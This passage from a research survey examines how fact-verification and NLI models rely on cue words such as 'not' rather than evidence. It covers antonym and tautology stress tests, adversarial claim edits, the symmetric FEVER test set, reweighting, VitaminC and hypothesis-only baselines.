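| Lind won the 1998 election | SUPPORTS | SUPPORTS | SUPPORTS |
| Lind lost the 1998 election | REFUTES | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |
| Lind won the 1998 election, and false is still false | SUPPORTS | SUPPORTS | NOT ENOUGH INFO |
| Lind won the 1998 election, and false is not true | SUPPORTS | REFUTES | NOT ENOUGH INFO |

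The cue-driven verifier misses the real change in the second row and reacts to an irrelevant one in the fourth. Both verifiers fail on the fourth row, so accuracy on that row alone can't distinguish them. The third row can distinguish them because it adds an equally odd phrase of the same length without "not".

Inserting a negative cue is a useful test only when the claim's correct verdict is not REFUTES. If the evidence were that Lind came second, the claim would already be refuted, and the cue-driven verifier would get the fourth row right by accident.

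### Antonym tests on inference models

The main evidence about antonyms comes from NLI models, not from verifiers trained on FEVER. In 2018, Naik and colleagues published a set of "stress tests" for six NLI models that encode sentences as vectors. In the antonym test, the second sentence of each pair repeats the first with one word replaced by its opposite, so the correct label is contradiction. The models did poorly, which Naik and colleagues attributed to their dependence on word overlap. Thorne and Vlachos cite this result and its proposed cause as a possible explanation for the failures of FEVER systems on negated claims.

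Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, examined the effect of single words more closely. They took premises from SNLI's training set and replaced one word, or occasionally a short noun phrase, to make each hypothesis. A synonym or a more general term gives entailment, as when "very sad" becomes "very unhappy". An antonym or a mutually exclusive alternative, such as "blue" for "red", gives contradiction. Every replacement word already occurred in SNLI's training data, so none was new to models trained on it.

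They tested four networks. Two of them, decomposable attention and ESIM, are designs that Thorne and Vlachos later tested on FEVER with gold evidence. The third, a residual-stacked encoder, represents each sentence separately. The fourth, KIM, adds information to ESIM from WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings. They also wrote a simple program that uses WordNet to look up how the original word relates to its replacement. They trained the networks on SNLI alone, and all figures are percentage accuracies.

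| Model | SNLI test | All new pairs | Antonyms | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7 | 51.9 | 46.7 | 97.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | 72.0 | 99.7 |
| Residual-stacked encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | 61.9 | 86.1 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 | 83.6 | 92.1 |
| WordNet lookup | – | 85.8 | 95.1 | 70.5 |

(The antonym column pools the test's two antonym categories, which contain 1,853 pairs.)

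The three networks without WordNet lost 22 to 33 percentage points of accuracy on the new pairs. Faulty labels cannot explain most of this drop, because Glockner and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 94.1% on the new test, compared with 87.7% on SNLI.

The synonym pairs serve as a control. Decomposable attention got 97.5% of them right, which suggests that replacing a word doesn't cause errors simply by making a sentence unfamiliar. Glockner and colleagues suggest that the networks treated high word overlap as a sign of entailment, which gives the right answer for synonyms and the wrong one for antonyms. But the networks can't have relied on overlap alone, or they would have got almost every antonym wrong.

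The score for all new pairs is harder to interpret. Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, higher than any score in the table. For this reason, Glockner and colleagues warn against using the set as a main test.

Two further breakdowns of the results suggest why antonyms are difficult. ESIM's accuracy was 40.2% on test pairs whose two words had never appeared on opposite sides of a contradiction in training, 70.6% when they had appeared there one to four times, and 98.5% when they had appeared there 100 or more times. ESIM had apparently learned many opposites one pair at a time. Decomposable attention kept its pretrained word vectors fixed, and its accuracy on contradictions fell from 46.2% to 20.2% as the two words' vectors became more similar. Opposites such as "won" and "lost" occur in similar contexts, which tends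 to give them similar vectors.

Adding WordNet to ESIM raised accuracy by almost 12 points on antonyms but by only 0.7 on the ordinary SNLI test. These failures therefore seem to come from missing knowledge of word meanings. This is a different fault from relying on a cue in the hypothesis or failing to process "not", although all three can produce the same wrong verdict. More varied training data helped somewhat. Adding MultiNLI, an NLI dataset covering several genres, raised decomposable attention's accuracy on the new pairs from 51.9% to 65.8%.

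The 2018 FEVER verifiers would probably also have missed many antonyms, since some used these designs. But a Wikipedia sentence rarely matches a claim in all but one word, so word overlap would be a weaker signal. The results also don't carry over to later verifiers, because Glockner and colleagues ran their tests before the release of BERT, whose pretraining gives it much more information about words.

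### The closest tests on FEVER

Experiments on FEVER have mostly replaced words with others of similar meaning, which should leave the verdict unchanged. For the 2019 competition, Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (*DeSePtion*, 2020) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a claim and keeps the most damaging versions. They searched for synonyms and for more general or more specific terms that would make a model trained on claims and gold evidence give the wrong verdict. For example, "created" might become "established", and "leader" "chief". They then removed ungrammatical claims and incorrect labels by hand.

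Of the resulting 174 claims, 92 were supported, 57 were refuted and 25 were labeled NOT ENOUGH INFO. The competition systems' average error rate was 70% for both supported and refuted claims and 38% for the rest. These rates count missing evidence as an error, which can't occur for NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. They also don't measure how often an ordinary synonym causes an error, because the algorithm searched for replacements that would fool a model.

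Hidey and colleagues' own system often gave the wrong verdict even when it had found the right evidence. On the development portion of these claims, it found the correct evidence for 75.71% of those that needed it but gave the correct verdict for only 29.76% of all the claims. These percentages fit a sample of 84 claims, 70 of which had annotated evidence. In that case, the system found the evidence for 53 claims, but its FEVER score of 26.19% implies only 22 fully correct answers, so it gave the wrong verdict for at least 31 of those 53 claims.

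This result suggests that an antonym test on FEVER would need a synonym control. If a verifier's score fell 30 points when "won" became "lost" and 20 points when "won" became "triumphed in", much of the first drop would be unrelated to the reversal in meaning.

Automatic word replacement can also make claims invalid. When Thorne only translated claims into another language and back, 79.4% of the checked results were valid. Replacing words with WordNet synonyms before translating reduced the valid share to a third, even though Thorne kept only the 5% of results that the translation model scored highest.

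### Inserting a tautology

A tautology is true in every situation, so adding one to a claim does not change when the claim is true. In the notation used earlier, the set C stays the same, and so does the correct verdict. Naik and colleagues used this property in three of their stress tests, which *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (2020) describes:

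- For the negation test, they added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set.
- For the word-overlap test, they added "and true is true" to the same hypotheses.
- For the length test, they added "and true is true" five times to the end of each premise.

The 2020 paper suggests that the word "not" may push a model towards predicting contradiction. A drop in accuracy on the negation test doesn't establish this by itself, because the model may have handled an odd sentence badly. The models also lost accuracy on the word-overlap test, which contains no negation, but they lost more on the negation test. Both the odd additions and the negative words therefore seem to contribute to the drop.

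A simple subtraction separates the two. Let A₀ be the accuracy on the unedited claims, Aₙ the accuracy with a neutral phrase added, and A꜀ the accuracy with a cue phrase added. Then:

A₀ − A꜀ = (A₀ − Aₙ) + (Aₙ − A꜀)

The first bracket is the accuracy lost to unfamiliar text, and the second is the additional accuracy lost to the cue. If the three accuracies were 90%, 80% and 55%, the cue would account for 25 of the 35 points lost.

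This works only if the two phrases are as alike as possible and go in the same position in the same claims. The two phrases that Naik and colleagues added to hypotheses are close but not ideal, because the negation phrase is one word longer and adds "false" as well as "not". "And false is still false" would be a better control, since it is as long as the negation phrase and also contains "false". Recording which wrong verdicts the model gives also helps. If a model has learned that "not" goes with REFUTES, its new errors should mostly be REFUTES, whereas general confusion could produce either wrong verdict.

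Thorne and colleagues noted in 2019 that the same method could be used to edit FEVER claims, but did not include it among their own attacks. *FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) tested fact verification systems with 17 small edits to claims. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) reports that tautologies were among the most disruptive of these edits, both for older systems and for large language models. Typing errors were also among the most disruptive, which suggests that much of the problem may be sensitivity to unusual text of any kind. A ranking of edits by the damage they cause cannot separate this sensitivity from an effect of cue words.

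Other researchers have searched automatically for trigger words that change a verifier's verdict. Liu and colleagues report that these words are particularly effective at turning SUPPORTS into REFUTES, as one would expect if negative cues were responsible.

### "Definitely" and "certainly"

The rules that Thorne and Vlachos wrote for FEVER also insert words, but always together with a negation. "X is a Y" becomes "X is not a Y", "X is definitely not a Y" or "X is certainly not a Y". They added these intensifiers only where they judged that doing so would not affect the relation between claim and evidence. In the thesis, 10 of the 25 templates for simple negation contain "definitely" or "certainly".

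The published scores pool these templates with the others, so they don't show the effect of the intensifiers. The released rules would allow a comparison, because "is not a" and "is definitely not a" turn the same original into claims with the same verdict. A difference in accuracy between them would measure the effect of "definitely" on a negated claim. The rules can't be used to measure its effect on a claim without negation, because none of the 103 produces a sentence like "Bullitt is definitely a movie directed by Peter Yates".

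There is also little reason to expect "definitely" to be a strong cue in FEVER, since it is not among the ten leading REFUTES phrases that Schuster and colleagues published. It might work better as the neutral insertion in a test of "not" than as a cue.

### Rules that a program found

Thorne and colleagues also tried Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules (SEARs), a method that finds rewriting rules automatically. It paraphrases claims by machine translation and selects paraphrases that change a model's verdict. It then extracts general replacement rules from them and keeps a small set that causes many errors with little duplication. Some rules were harmless, such as replacing "movie" with "film". Others deleted "only", changed "a" to "the" or replaced the final full stop with ", not a movie".

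Such edits often changed the correct verdict or made the claim ungrammatical. In the 2019 study, 62.5% of the claims produced by the best set of FEVER rules were valid, compared with 89.5% for the handwritten rules. In the thesis, rules found by attacking three other FEVER models produced only 18.3% to 27.5% valid claims. Complete systems made errors on about half of the claims from these rules, but that is weak evidence about the systems because most of the claims had a faulty label or sentence.

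The search method makes this problem likely because it selects edits that change the model's verdict, and a verdict can change either because the model relies on a cue or because the edit altered the meaning. Deleting "only" may both remove a cue and alter the meaning. In the earlier "Giada at Home" example, a verifier that treats "only" as a sign of REFUTES might change its verdict when the word is removed, but a verifier that interprets the sentence correctly should also change its verdict.

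The phrase ", not a movie" is similarly ambiguous. It adds one of FEVER's strongest cue words, which may be why the search selected it, but its effect on a claim's truth depends on the claim. "Bullitt is an action thriller, not a movie" is false, but the phrase could be correct in a claim about a television series, and it makes no sense after "Bullitt was directed by Peter Yates". Interpreting a changed verdict therefore requires knowing which claim received the phrase and what the new verdict was.

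### Why each edited claim needs checking

The main risk in swapping antonyms is that the evidence refutes both the original claim and the edited one, since contraries can both be false. Glockner and colleagues avoided this by editing the premise itself. A premise always entails itself, so replacing a word in it with an incompatible one should produce a contradiction.

Even then, their labels depend on SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event, so "The president visited Mississippi" contradicts "The president visited Alabama". In FEVER, evidence of a visit to Alabama leaves open whether the president also visited Mississippi, so the verdict would be NOT ENOUGH INFO. The same applies when a man is holding a saxophone in one sentence and an electric guitar in the other. A FEVER test built from these word pairs would need new labels.

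A replacement that works in one sentence can also be wrong in another. Replacing "Jordan" with "Syria" is reasonable in a sentence about countries but not in one about Michael Jordan. Glockner and colleagues discarded hypotheses in which the new word formed a rare combination with its neighbour, then asked three people to check each remaining pair. They dropped a pair if any checker found the new sentence incorrect or ungrammatical.

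Inserting a word can change a claim's strength or scope. If the evidence shows only that Lind was the likely winner, it supports "Lind probably won" but not "Lind definitely won". Word order also matters, since "Lind definitely did not win" denies that Lind won, while "Lind did not definitely win" denies only that the win was certain. Thorne's templates use the first order.

Tautologies avoid most of these problems, but Thorne and Vlachos point out that people would rarely write "and true is true". A phrase that the claim already implies is more natural, as in "Lind won the 1998 election and did not lose it". The added phrase contains FEVER's leading cue, "did not", but does not change the verdict. "Lind won the 1998 election and really did win it" could serve as the control.

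Liu and colleagues require an effective attack to preserve fluency and keep labels consistent, so that a model's errors reflect faulty reasoning. Hidey and colleagues kept labels consistent by checking their word substitutions by hand. Thorne checked only a sample from each method, which is enough to estimate how many claims are faulty but leaves any faulty claims outside the sample in the test.

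Thorne's check has a further weakness for claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. An edited claim keeps this label if the original claim entails it, but the evidence may support the weaker claim without settling the original. Suppose the evidence calls Lind a politician but does not mention Lind's nationality, so "Lind is a Norwegian politician" is labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. If an edit deletes "Norwegian", the new claim passes the check because the original entails it, but its correct label is SUPPORTS.

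## Paired examples in which the claim alone cannot decide

The edits described so far change the claim but not the evidence. If adding "not" to a claim changes the verdict to REFUTES, the verifier may have compared the new claim with the evidence, or it may only have reacted to the word. Changing the evidence while keeping the claim fixed removes this ambiguity, because a verifier that relies only on the claim's wording would give the same verdict. Schuster and colleagues made both kinds of change to every example in their 2019 test set.

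### From one pair to four

Schuster and colleagues took a FEVER claim with its evidence and wrote a second claim and evidence sentence by hand. The new pair had to have the same verdict as the original but express a contrary fact, so that each claim would have the opposite verdict with the other pair's evidence.

One of the original claims is "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers". The evidence refutes it, because the basketball player was the team's point guard for 13 seasons. The new claim is "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers", and the new evidence, which is fictional, refutes that: "He played for the Giants and no other team." Crossing the two claims with the two pieces of evidence gives four pairs:

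| Claim | Real evidence (13 seasons with the Lakers) | Invented evidence (only the Giants) |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | REFUTES (the original pair) | SUPPORTS |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |

A claim-only rule gives each claim a single verdict, so it is right exactly once in each row. Any such rule therefore has 50% accuracy on complete sets of four. A rule based only on the evidence also scores 50%, because it is right exactly once in each column.

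The upper right cell holds a negated claim that the evidence supports, which is rare in FEVER. Here every negated claim appears with both verdicts, so a verifier cannot get both right from the word "not" alone.

The pattern of errors within a set also helps identify a fault. The next table adds three simplified verifiers. The first outputs REFUTES for claims with "not" and SUPPORTS for all others. The second compares claim and evidence correctly but skips the word "not". The third ignores the evidence and labels the claim using what it learned about Johnson's career before training on FEVER.

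| Claim and evidence | Correct verdict | Reads "not" as REFUTES | Ignores "not" | Judges from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not play, real | REFUTES | right | wrong | right |
| Did not play, invented | SUPPORTS | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Played, real | SUPPORTS | right | right | right |
| Played, invented | REFUTES | wrong | right | wrong |

All three score 50%, but the one that ignores "not" fails on the negated claim, while the other two fail on the invented evidence. This set therefore can't distinguish reliance on cue words from reliance on memory, but claims without a negation can. Another original claim, "Telemundo is a English-language television network", becomes "Telemundo is a Spanish-language television network". Neither version contains a negative cue, so a verifier that gets both right with the real evidence and both wrong with the invented evidence is probably using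 memory.

### What the published scores measure

The full set has 956 pairs, made from 99 supported and 140 refuted original pairs. Two people labelled a random sample of 285 pairs, choosing among all three verdicts, and agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases (Cohen's kappa of 0.88). Schuster and colleagues tested three verifiers trained on FEVER. The middle column covers the supported and refuted claims in the ordinary development set.

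| Verifier | FEVER development set (%) | Symmetric test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 |

The paper's introduction gives 58.7% as NSMN's accuracy on the symmetric test set, but the results table more accurately calls the scored pairs "generated". *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* (Schmaltz and Beam, 2020) reprints BERT's 58.3% and reports 717 scored pairs, which is three new pairs for each of the 239 originals, without the originals themselves.

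This changes what the scores mean, because 50% is no longer the expected result for a claim-only rule. In each set, the new claim appears twice, so the rule gets it right once. The original claim appears only with the invented evidence, where its verdict is the reverse of the original one. A rule that was right about the original pair is therefore wrong here. If a claim-only rule gets a share a of the originals right, then

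accuracy on the new pairs = (1 + (1 − a)) / 3 = (2 − a) / 3.

A rule that got half of the originals right would score 50% on the new pairs, and one that got them all right would score 33.3%.

NSMN got all the original pairs right because Schuster and colleagues picked them at random from the cases it had judged correctly, so that they could measure the drop on the new pairs. NSMN's 58.7% should therefore be compared with 33.3%, which is about 25 points lower. This gives considerably stronger support for the conclusion that NSMN used the evidence than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

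Including the original pairs makes the calculation more exact. NSMN was right on about 421 of the 717 new pairs and all 239 originals, or 69.0% of the full set. If A is the accuracy on the full set, the share of claims judged correctly with both pieces of evidence must be at least 2A − 1, since every other claim adds at most one correct verdict out of two. The share also can't be higher than A. NSMN therefore correctly reversed its verdict when the evidence changed for between 38% and 69% of the claims.

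Schuster and colleagues did not report ESIM's and BERT's accuracy on the originals, so the same bound isn't available for those models. ESIM's score is also close to the 52.9% that a program would get by outputting SUPPORTS for every new pair. Because more of the originals were refuted than supported, 379 of the 717 new pairs are supported.

### Invented evidence as a second difficulty

A verifier that doesn't use cue words may still fail on the new pairs because their evidence is strange. The statement that Johnson played for "the Giants and no other team" requires an extra inference and would appear in few biographies. In another new evidence sentence, Aristotle "missed the opportunity to join Plato's Academy in Athens" and never visited the place.

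Schmaltz and Beam separated the new pairs by whether the evidence was real. They tested their own BERT-based model, which searches for evidence and assigns the verdict in one network.

| Pairs | Number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New claim, real evidence | 239 | 81.6 |
| Either claim, invented evidence | 478 | 50.4 |
| All new pairs | 717 | 60.8 |

They describe the 50.4% as essentially no better than chance, but a rule that used only the claim would have done far worse. A rule that scores 81.6% on the new claims with real evidence must score 18.4% on the same claims with invented evidence. On the original claims with invented evidence, it would be right only where it had been wrong about the original pair, or about 7% of the time if it matched the model's 92.6% accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims. These two scores average 13%. Since the model scored 50.4%, the invented evidence must often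 have changed its verdict.

Schmaltz and Beam suggest that invented evidence is hard for two reasons. Some of it changes what kind of thing the subject is, for example from a television show to a music album, which may conflict with what the model has already learned. Rewriting a single Wikipedia sentence can also leave wording that is unusual for the encyclopedia. Their model also measures how closely each case matches its evidence and possible labels. When they kept only the cases that matched about as closely as correctly judged training examples, accuracy with invented evidence rose from 50.4% to 66.2%, though only 43% of those pairs remained. Accuracy on new claims with real evidence rose to 89.9%, which left a gap of 24 points, so unfamiliar text seems to explain only part of the failure.

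Some labels are also doubtful. One set pairs the new claim "Tim Roth is an American actor" with the real evidence that Roth is an English actor and director. The construction labels this pair REFUTES, but under FEVER's guidelines it should be NOT ENOUGH INFO, as in the Shakira example. Such errors can't explain most of the low scores. Even if every disagreement in the checked sample concerned a new pair, about 8% of the new pairs would be affected, whereas NSMN got 41% of the new pairs wrong.

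### Later runs of the same test

Several groups have since trained BERT on FEVER and tested it on these pairs, mostly as a baseline for methods meant to reduce bias. Schuster, Shah and colleagues reported an average of five runs in notes published with the data. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) also reports an average of five, and *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) an average of six. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2020) reports a single figure.

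| BERT trained by | FEVER development set (%) | New pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, original paper | 86.2 | 58.3 |
| Schuster and colleagues, five runs | 85.85 | 57.46 |
| Utama and colleagues | 85.8 | 57.9 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 85.99 | 56.49 |
| Sanh and colleagues | 85.61 | 55.13 |

The result is easy to reproduce. BERT scores between 55% and 58%, and the original paper's figure is the highest of the five.

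Sanh and colleagues also tested TinyBERT, a version of BERT with 4 million parameters instead of 110 million. It scored 69.43% on the development set but 43.10% on the symmetric test. By the formula above, a claim-only rule that got 69.43% of the originals right would score 43.5% there. The match may be partly luck, because the originals were not a random sample of FEVER claims and the model could also output NOT ENOUGH INFO. Still, TinyBERT, unlike BERT, behaved much like a claim-only classifier.

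Scores from a second version of the data are not comparable with these. Schuster and colleagues later released 708 pairs for development and 712 for testing. Schmaltz and Beam note that the test portion includes some unmodified originals, which are easier. In runs by Utama and colleagues, BERT scored 57.9% on the first version and 64.4% on the second.

### Reweighting the training examples

The symmetric set shows that verifiers fail when the claim is no longer a guide to the verdict, but the failure alone doesn't show that cue words caused it. Schuster and colleagues tested the cause by weakening the cues in training. They kept all the claims, evidence and labels, and gave each training example i a weight of 1 + αᵢ, where αᵢ is positive. For a phrase w and a verdict c, let

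b(w, c) = total weight of claims with phrase w and verdict c / total weight of claims with phrase w.

They chose the weights to minimise

Σ over phrases of [the largest b(w, c) among the three verdicts] + λ‖α‖₂.

The first term is smallest when each phrase is equally common under all three verdicts. The second keeps the weights from growing too large. Training then proceeds as usual, except that each example's error is multiplied by its weight.

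"Did not", the strongest REFUTES cue, shows how much this changes. Schuster and colleagues give its distribution in their conference slides:

| Verdict | Ordinary training data (%) | After reweighting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS | 11 | 29 |
| REFUTES | 83 | 35 |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | 6 | 36 |

If the refuted claims kept a weight of about 1, each supported claim with "did not" would have to count roughly six times, and each NOT ENOUGH INFO claim roughly fourteen times.

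Reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs from 58.3% to 61.6% and ESIM's from 55.9% to 59.3%. On the ordinary development set, BERT lost 1.6 points and ESIM 4.8. Schuster and colleagues attributed these losses to bias in the development set, which the reweighted models could no longer exploit. In later runs, BERT's gain persisted but its loss mostly disappeared. Five-run averages in Schuster and colleagues' notes show a gain of 4.2 points on the new pairs and no loss on the development set, and Utama and colleagues found a gain of 3.8 and a loss of 0.3. BERT could apparently judge the ordinary claims about as well when single phrases were less predictive of the answer.

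Only the weights on the training data changed, so the gain is evidence that cue words cause some of BERT's errors. The gain is small, since four points is about 30 of the 717 pairs, or a tenth of those errors. Cue words may be responsible for more, because the method reduces each phrase's correlation with the labels separately, and a network can still combine several weak signals. Training a claim-only classifier on the reweighted data would show how much bias remained, but the paper reports no such test.

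The gain could come from less reliance on "did not" as a cue, better processing of negation, or both. Giving six times the weight to supported claims with "did not" weakens the cue, but it also trains the verifier more heavily on negated claims that the evidence supports. Comparing the gain on pairs with and without a negation would help separate these explanations, but the published scores combine the two kinds of pair.

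### VitaminC

Schuster and colleagues wrote 239 sets by hand but considered a symmetric training set too expensive. Two years later, in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) found a cheaper source of contrasting evidence in Wikipedia's revision history. When an editor changes a fact, the old and new sentences are nearly identical but support different claims.

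"Get Your Vitamin C!" collected about 200 million Wikipedia revisions and used a BERT classifier to select some 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact. Annotators confirmed 107,056 of them. For each, they wrote two claims where possible, one supported by the old sentence and refuted by the new, and the other the reverse. If the revision did not allow an outright contradiction, they used the label NOT ENOUGH INFO instead of refuted. For example, one revision raised the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany from 349 to 444. The old sentence refutes the claim that there had been more than 400 cases, and the new one supports it. Annotators avoided copying exact figures where they could, so that supported claims would not share more words with their evidence than refuted claims did.

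The VitaminC dataset has 325,724 pairs of claim and evidence from real revisions. Another 163,180 pairs extend FEVER claims with invented evidence, using the same method as the symmetric set. On the pairs from real revisions, a claim-only classifier scored 50%, the same as always answering SUPPORTS. On the pairs with invented evidence, no claim-only rule can score above 50%, because each claim appears with both verdicts.

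The main verifier was ALBERT, a variant of BERT that shares parameters between layers. The last column of the table gives the share of FEVER claims whose verdict changed when contrasting evidence replaced the original evidence. This share would be zero for a verifier that used only the claim.

| Training data | Real revisions (%) | Invented evidence (%) | Symmetric set (%) | Verdict changed (%) |
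|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 54.78 | 79.18 | 81.18 | 55.53 |
| FEVER and MultiNLI | 55.93 | 82.26 | 85.67 | 61.90 |
| VitaminC | 86.16 | 89.78 | 90.17 | 84.11 |
| VitaminC and FEVER | 86.26 | 91.05 | 91.57 | 85.89 |

ALBERT's 81.18% and BERT's 58% appear to come from different versions of the symmetric test set. The symmetric-set percentages reported alongside ALBERT's score all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 712, the size of the second version's test portion. In the same experiments, BERT trained on FEVER scored 73.60%.

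With FEVER training alone, ALBERT changed its verdict on just over half the claims. On the rest, it may have relied on the claim or on memory, or missed a small difference in the evidence. Its score of 54.78% on real revisions is weaker evidence of reliance on cues, because about half of those claims concern quantities, and FEVER rarely requires comparisons such as 444 with "more than 400".

Training on VitaminC helped greatly, and more data can't be the whole reason. In a separate experiment, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay held the training set at 100,000 examples and replaced FEVER pairs with VitaminC pairs. Accuracy on the symmetric set rose as the VitaminC share grew. This fits the view that verifiers learn to neglect the evidence when trained on FEVER's one-sided claims. But a third of VitaminC was made by the same method as the symmetric set, so some of the gain may also come from familiarity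 with rewritten sentences. Adding MultiNLI to FEVER raised accuracy on the symmetric set by 4.5 points without any contrasting evidence, so part of the benefit seems to come from more varied training data.

In one trial, GPT-3 made errors that are hard to attribute to FEVER's cues. It had not been fine-tuned on either dataset, and its prompt contained six solved examples. Given evidence that the Walt Disney Company is the only owner of Cartoon Network, GPT-3 answered "Neither" to the claim that Turner Broadcasting System owns it. It also rejected the claim that fewer than 90,000 people live in Beaverton, Oregon, although the evidence gave the population as 86,205. The trial used only a handful of cases, and the authors call it exploratory.

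### Recent uses

Researchers still use both datasets in 2026, often for purposes other than ranking verifiers. Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, used claims from the symmetric set as a negative control. Their classifier received only BERT's internal representation of each claim, without the evidence, so it should have performed at chance. Its AUC was 0.507, where 0.5 is chance, and it did better than chance on three other datasets. Liu and colleagues describe a version of the symmetric attack in which GPT-4 writes the new pairs, so people don't have to write them by hand.

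VitaminC is now used for training as well as testing. *R2VC* (2026) trains a fact-checking system of the same name on VitaminC and evaluates it on FEVER. Aarnes and Setty extracted 5,227 cases in which the same claim has opposite verdicts solely because a number in the evidence changed. These cases test specifically whether a model can compare numbers, much as the Magic Johnson set tests whether it uses the evidence.

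The pairs are only useful if they are kept together. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method for returning evidence on both sides of a claim, and tests it on VitaminC because FEVER usually supplies only one side. One of its measures is the accuracy of a single final verdict, which required excluding every claim with evidence on both sides because no single verdict is correct for those claims. Of the 804 claims left, 803 were supported, so a program that always answered SUPPORTS would score 99.9%.

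## The same shortcut in natural language inference, and why models learn it

When Schuster and colleagues reduced the influence of FEVER's cue words during training, BERT's errors on the symmetric set fell by only about a tenth. This result doesn't settle how much of the problem comes from cue words and how much from one unusual dataset. Research on NLI helps with both questions. In 2018, two groups independently found that a classifier could often predict the label of an NLI example from the hypothesis alone, and that negation words were among the clues. Later studies explain why training rewards such clues and why deleting them is a poor remedy.

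### How far the two tasks match

If the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, SUPPORTS, REFUTES and NOT ENOUGH INFO correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. A verifier that outputs REFUTES because a claim contains "did not" makes the same mistake as an NLI model that outputs contradiction because a hypothesis contains "nobody".

NLI is an imperfect match for fact verification. An NLI model is given its premise, so NLI tests can't reveal errors caused by a failed search for evidence. A model may also have learned whether a FEVER claim is true before it sees any evidence. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) point out that earlier researchers had excluded world facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" from NLI for this reason.

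Contradictions are also easier to write in SNLI than in FEVER, because SNLI's premises are photo captions. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), annotators treat a caption as a complete description of the important people, objects and actions in the scene. An annotator can therefore contradict almost any caption by describing a different scene. For example, SNLI's instructions gave "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction of "Two dogs are running through a field". FEVER had stricter rules for refutation, so its annotators had fewer easy alternatives to negation.

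### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak and colleagues used InferSent, the network that Schuster and colleagues later trained on FEVER claims. Neither classifier received the premise.

| Dataset | Most common label (%) | fastText (%) | InferSent (%) |
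|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

BERT's claim-only accuracy of about 62% on FEVER falls between the SNLI and MultiNLI results, though BERT is a stronger model.

Poliak and colleagues tested eight other datasets. On four of them, the classifier did no better than a baseline that always gives the most common label. The gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two datasets for which people had written hypotheses to fit a given label. But the classifier also beat the baseline by 21 points on an automatically built dataset whose hypotheses filled templates such as "X was sentient", apparently because it had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. This is knowledge of word meanings, so a high hypothesis-only score doesn't always come from annotators'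 habits.

In SNLI and MultiNLI, annotators' habits seem to be the main cause. Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. So were "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because many of the photos show dogs. In the 2025 analysis of SNLI, every hypothesis with "nobody is" was a contradiction.

Negation is still only a small part of SNLI's problem. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that 58.4% of SNLI examples with a negation were contradictions, but only 3.3% of contradictions contained one. These figures imply that about 1.9% of all examples contain a negation. A program that answered "contradiction" for those examples and guessed on the rest would beat chance by half a percentage point, so other words must account for most of the 33-point gain. Negation matters more in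 MultiNLI, where "no" alone appears in 7.6% of contradictions.

Gururangan and colleagues also divided the test examples into "easy" ones, which fastText had classified correctly without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it had not. ESIM, given both sentences, scored 92.6% on SNLI's easy examples and 71.3% on its hard ones. On MultiNLI's familiar genres, it scored 86.2% and 59.3%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But fastText got every hard example wrong by definition, so ESIM's 71.3% suggests that it also learned a good deal from the premise, as Srikanth and Rudinger later found for RoBERTa.

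### BERT and the argument test

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), cue words accounted for nearly all of BERT's apparent success. The task gives a system a claim and a reason, and the system chooses between two warrants, which are assumptions that link the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the task, concluded that a system could not solve it from the presence of particular words and phrases alone.

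In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained BERT on the task 20 times. The best run reached 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. When they withheld the claim and the reason, leaving only the two warrants and no argument to understand, the best run still reached 71%.

Adding the reason back raised the best result from 71% to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. Niven and Kao added these gains of four and two points to the 71% to account for the full 77%. This is weak evidence because each figure is the best of several runs. On average, adding the reason to the warrants lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 60.0%.

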